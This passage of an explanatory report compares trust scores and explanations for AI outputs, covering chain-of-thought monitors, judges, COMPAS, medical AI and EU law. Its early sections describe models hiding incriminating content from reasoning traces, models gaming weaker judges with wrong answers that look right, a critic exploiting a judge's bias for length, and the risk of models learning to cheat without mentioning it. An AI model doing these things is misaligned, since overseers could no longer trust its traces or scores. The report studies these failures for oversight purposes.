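Both methods need labelled problems for training. Using them where no one knows the answers assumes that a model that learns to write checkable solutions to easy problems will also write them for hard ones.

### Monitors that read reasoning traces

Automated monitoring combines an explanation with a score by having a separate model read a model's reasoning trace and turn it into a score or an alarm. Unlike a person reading the trace, the monitor can have a fixed threshold and a measured error rate. Developers mainly use monitors to look for misbehaviour, such as cheating on a coding test, but monitors could also look for signs that an answer is wrong.

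Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must need a written trace for complex reasoning, the trace must be readable, and it must reflect the computation behind the output. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and catch it better with the trace than with the model's actions alone. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish evidence on some of these conditions, but none covers all five, and the companies measure them differently.

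The latest measurements suggest that traces are becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its traces, and better able to control what they contain. The decline appears at most output lengths, according to a passage quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than the company's earlier models but says its traces are still legible and informative. They also cite Anthropic's audits, which consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models.

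Less informative traces also make a drop in misbehaviour flags harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better behaviour, and other tests support that view. But if the flags depended at all on the traces, some of the drop could be due to Astra's traces revealing less. Telling these explanations apart would require an independent record of what the model did.

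Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, measured how often traces leave out something that influenced the answer. They add a fact to a question and compare how often the model gives a particular answer with the fact (p₁) and without it (p₀). If the fact makes the answer more common, the smallest share of those answers that it must have influenced is

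R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

The monitorability score is *a*/*R*, capped at 1, where *a* is the share of the traces behind those answers that acknowledge the influence. Suppose a model makes the right diagnosis 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 30% when it doesn't. Then *R* is 0.4, so knowing the patient's sex influenced at least 40% of the right diagnoses the model made with that information. If only 4% of the traces behind those diagnoses acknowledge the influence, the score is 0.1.

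In a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of right answers and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either influence. These figures cover only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a trace, so the trace helped produce the answer rather than only justifying one the model already had. The model may have needed the trace for another part of the task, such as converting laboratory values, while the patient's sex affected the answer without being mentioned.

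Bürger and colleagues tested fairly small open models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. They suspect that traces do reveal a factor when the model has to reason about it at length. If so, monitors are better suited to catching a plan with many steps than a bias that requires no reasoning steps.

### When training targets the signal

Developers may be tempted to train a model to get good scores from a judge, a probe or a trace monitor. The model can raise its score by giving more right answers or by giving wrong answers that look right, and training that rewards only the score reinforces both.

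Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. When it accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right increase by a factor of 4.5. If training raises those rates to 95% and 76%, acceptance increases the odds by a factor of only 1.25. The model's average score has gone up, but a high score is now only weak evidence that an answer is right.

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard maths problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answer. The reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with the truth. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Developers with labelled answers could stop training at the peak, but without labels they would see only the rising reward.

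Training against explanations carries the same risk. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise a model for traces that mention cheating, it may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. A probe could also lose its value if training changed the activations it reads but not the behaviour it was supposed to detect. An organisation therefore has a reason to keep at least one signal out of training and use it only for checking.

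Another option is to train a critic alongside the model. In Kenton and colleagues' debate version, the same model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, and the critic earned a reward when the judge rejected an answer. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, and held up as training went on. Debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by training without labels.

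The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50–150 words, which restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

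## What do explanations provide that a trust score cannot?

A trust score indicates how likely an output is to be right, but some people mainly need to know something else. A customer who was refused a loan may want to know why, even if the bank's prediction was correct. A regulator may suspect discrimination, an engineer may be looking for a fault, and a doctor may have to justify a treatment to a patient.

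### Accurate predictions with bad reasons

Suppose an employer uses a model to predict which job applicants would leave within two years. Of 1,000 applicants, half of them women, 200 have a long career break on their CV. Of those 200, 160 are women who took parental leave. Among the firm's past staff, 70% of people with such a break left within two years, compared with 20% of everyone else. The model predicts that all 200 will leave and the other 800 will stay. If the applicants behave like past staff, the model is correct for 780 of them, made up of 140 who leave and 640 who stay.

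A hiring model might reject applicants solely because they took a career break. A calibrated trust score correctly gives its predictions about these applicants a 70% chance of being right, and its other predictions 80%. Similar past cases also support the predictions. A recruiter who sees only the score has no sign that anything is wrong. Feature weights would show that the career break was the whole reason for each of these rejections, and the recruiter could object that the firm was turning women away for having had children. That objection holds however accurate the predictions are. The firm may even have caused the pattern, for example by refusing part-time work. If so, its records will keep matching the model's predictions.

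The model rejects 32% of the women and 8% of the men, and anyone who compares these rates will notice the gap without an explanation. But the rates don't show what caused the gap or whether the firm could defend it.

Explanations can also suggest a bad reason that the model never used. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only information correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. A model can closely reproduce another's outputs without using the same features. Anyone who objects to a model's reasons therefore needs a faithful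 explanation.

### Faults that the score doesn't reveal

Rudin also describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which some machines print on the image. A trust score might not expose such a fault. A hypothetical hospital uses portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds. Of its 200 patients with portable scans, 120 have pneumonia, as do 40 of its 800 other patients. A model that looks only for the word, and diagnoses pneumonia whenever the word appears, is right about 120 + 760 = 880 of the 1,000 patients. A calibrated score gives its diagnoses 60% for portable scans and 95% for the rest. This helps reviewers, who should look harder at the portable scans, but it doesn't show them that the model looks only for the word.

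Then the hospital starts using portable machines for everyone, and the model diagnoses pneumonia in every patient. If 16% of patients still have it, the model is right 16% of the time, while the score stays at 60%. Newly diagnosed cases would eventually reveal the drop, but not its cause. A heatmap highlighting the word could have revealed the fault before the change, and developers could have removed the word from the images and retrained the model.

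Müller's review found heatmaps most consistently helpful for finding flaws of this kind. Rudin is confident that an explanation would have exposed the "portable" shortcut. However, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), which defends explanations overall, cites an experiment in which they could fail to reveal spurious patterns of this sort.

### Contesting a decision

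COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If 1% of entries contain a typing error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a defendant's record is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A nearest-neighbour score calculated from the same record would use the same wrong entries, so an error would lower the score only if it made the record look unusual.

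The defendant may be the only person who knows that an entry is wrong, but has to learn which entries mattered. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* says an explanation should cover the main factors, the factors that decided the result, or the reasons for divergent results. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt". This gives the applicant something to dispute or change. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, since paying off debt may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another.

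People who use a prediction also need to know which factors it leaves out. COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already includes the crime's seriousness will give it too little weight. Even a very accurate trust score would not correct that mistake.

### Responsibility and hidden values

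In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that doctors can be responsible for a diagnosis they can't explain, because they already answer for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding them. In a later reply to critics, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they say doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and should understand the input data and its quality.

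A trust score can help establish a doctor's responsibility for an error. If the system displayed a score of 30% and the doctor accepted the output without checking it, the record shows that the doctor ignored a warning. But many failures begin with the people who chose the data or approved the system. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring recommend adding "institutional explanations", which describe who designed a system, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with its users. Neither a trust score nor an explanation of a single output includes that information.

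Some outputs also depend on value judgments. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may assume that a longer life is worth a certain amount of pain, and the patient may disagree. A score of 95% would mean only that the recommendation is probably right by the standard of whoever labelled the past cases. Durán and Jongsma think that patients need choices more than they need transparency, and suggest that systems list several treatments with their risks and side effects. This would help, but the order of the list might still reflect someone else's values.

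### Is proven reliability enough?

Some philosophers argue that in medicine, whether a system works matters more than how. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) responds to a well-known version of this argument by Alex John London. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. If a black box diagnoses 94% of 10,000 patients correctly and a simpler model 92%, choosing the simpler one means 200 fewer correct diagnoses. London calls it "simply a lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models across the board without assurance of some benefit that makes up for such losses.

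Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that patients benefit only if doctors use the system well, and that people are more inclined to reject algorithms they find opaque. In the same example, suppose doctors follow the black box in 60% of cases and the simpler model in 90%, whether or not the model is right, and that they are right 85% of the time when they don't follow it. The black box then leads to 9,040 correct diagnoses and the simpler model to 9,130.

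This is a good reason to test doctors and the system together, but it doesn't show that understanding is valuable in itself. Different acceptance rates would reverse the result, and explanations can also make people accept wrong outputs. A trial that measured patients' health, as the MASAI screening trial did with interval cancers, would be better evidence than the system's accuracy or the doctors' preferences.

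Durán and Jongsma offer a more general defence of reliability, which they call computational reliabilism. People are justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that usually gives trustworthy results. Evidence that a process is reliable can come from tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results aren't an artefact of the model's assumptions, the record of past use, and expert judgment. Explanations don't remove the need for such evidence. A tool that explains a black box is itself an algorithm, so someone has to establish that it is accurate, and using another tool to explain the first would raise the same problem.

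In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma accept that an uncertainty estimate can be one more sign of reliability, though not a sufficient one. A trust score could therefore have a place in their theory. Unlike the other evidence, it would apply to a single output rather than to the system as a whole.

Explanations also distinguish a justified belief from a justified action. Suppose an algorithm reliably predicts that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects. Both groups can trust the prediction equally and want to keep the baby safe, so more confidence in the prediction won't settle their disagreement.

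Véliz and colleagues point out that a reliable system can become unreliable when circumstances change. In their example, a system learns to diagnose cancer as more serious in patients who live near a toxic factory. After the factory closes, the system keeps giving the same diagnoses, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. The error is hard to spot because nobody can observe how a removed tumour would have developed. A trust score based on the old cases would still support these diagnoses. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment, which supports more testing as much as it supports transparency. But if an explanation showed that the patient's address had raised the estimate, a local doctor could question it as soon as the factory closed.

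The problem of explaining the explainer also arises in fewer cases than Durán and Jongsma suggest. A reader can check a quoted source or a path through a maze without trusting the tool that produced it, and a model simple enough to read needs no separate explainer.

### False reassurance about single patients

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) doubt current explanations for a different reason. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ghassemi's group thinks explanations can be useful in aggregate, but not for decisions about individual patients. Users often can't tell whether an explanation of a single case makes sense, so they rely on unfounded intuition. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, a doctor may assume that the model recognised the kidney, when it may have responded to something else in the same area. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring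 mention the especially worrying result that explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

Cinà and colleagues reply that this criticism applies mainly to images, because a single pixel has no meaning, while each entry in a health record does. If the explanation shows that the model treated a blood test as harmless and the doctor finds the result alarming, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust the output. Doctors who report such cases can also help developers find faults that affect many patients. Doctors could plausibly use explanations this way, but the experiments with feature weights on income and loan data, which also have meaningful entries, gave little sign that people catch more errors by doing so.

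Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring add that an explanation can be useful without being exact, as idealised scientific models are. They cite an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a change in the input would change the output. This kind of understanding helps people contest a decision or find a fault. Their claim that heatmaps help doctors reject wrong outputs is weaker, because the study they cite, by Senoner and colleagues, found this effect only among the factory workers.

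### Models that people can read

Rudin argues that people shouldn't have to choose between an unexplained black box and an explanation that only approximates it. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin therefore recommends models that are interpretable from the start. One method looks for the set of rules that makes this total as small as possible:

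(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the method produced a model that predicts arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

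It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, it is as accurate as COMPAS.

In another of Rudin's examples, a model estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release by adding up points. Two previous arrests count for one point, and so does being 18 to 24 at release. A total of two points means a 73% risk, and one point means 50%. Someone with two previous arrests whose age at release is wrongly recorded as 24 instead of 25 can see that correcting the entry would lower the estimated risk from 73% to 50%.

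The three-rule model also shows that a readable reason isn't always legitimate. It predicts from his age and sex alone that an 18-year-old man will be arrested, even if he has never committed an offence. Anyone who reads that rule can dispute whether a court should use it. A trust score might show that the prediction is often wrong for such men, but it would not prompt anyone to ask whether their sex should count at all.

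Rudin's argument is strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns, where simple models often match complex ones. Rudin says developers can build some interpretability into image models too, but a large language model has no equivalent short list of rules. A readable model can still be wrong about individuals. The three-rule model treats all men aged 18 to 20 alike, so a score based on other evidence could help show which of its predictions to doubt.

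Readers may also mistake an association for a cause. One well-known model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals gave asthma patients intensive care straight away. A doctor who could read the model might realise that using it to decide who needs that care would be dangerous, but another might conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

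In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares explanations, reliabilism and interpretable models, and considers interpretable models the most promising for medicine. Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, no organisation should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This would at least let others judge whether a black box's gain in accuracy is worth the loss of a readable reason.

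### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22, which Rudin quotes, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

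Rudin complained in 2018 that the law didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The EU's Court of Justice gave a partial answer in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The court ruled that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. It may be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. An organisation that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

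A trust score can't meet this requirement, because a customer who is told that the assessment is 92% likely to be correct still doesn't know which data counted against them or how. The word "actually" also suggests that a plausible reason written afterwards would be enough only if it matched what the system did.

Routing cases by trust score makes these rights more important, because no person decides the cases sent to the AI. Token human approval may not exempt these decisions from the rules. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

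The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 14, the people who oversee these systems must be able to override an output, understand the system's capacities and limitations, and interpret its output correctly. The article doesn't prescribe a particular kind of explanation, so a well-tested trust score could help an organisation comply. A score alone would probably not be enough, because overseers can't learn from it what information the system leaves out or where its developers never tested it.

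Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that has a significant adverse effect on them and relies on one of the Act's listed high-risk uses of AI. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a person made the final decision. It doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. An organisation could mention a trust score when describing the AI's role, but it would still have to explain the decision itself.

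Under the Act's original timetable, both articles would apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to December 2027 at the latest for those uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 14 would then not yet apply in December 2026. The proposal left the date for Article 86 unchanged but delayed the rules that define high-risk systems, which would make the Article 86 right difficult to use in the meantime. The GDPR rights don't depend on this timetable, so in December 2026 they are the more reliable basis for demanding an explanation of a fully automated decision.
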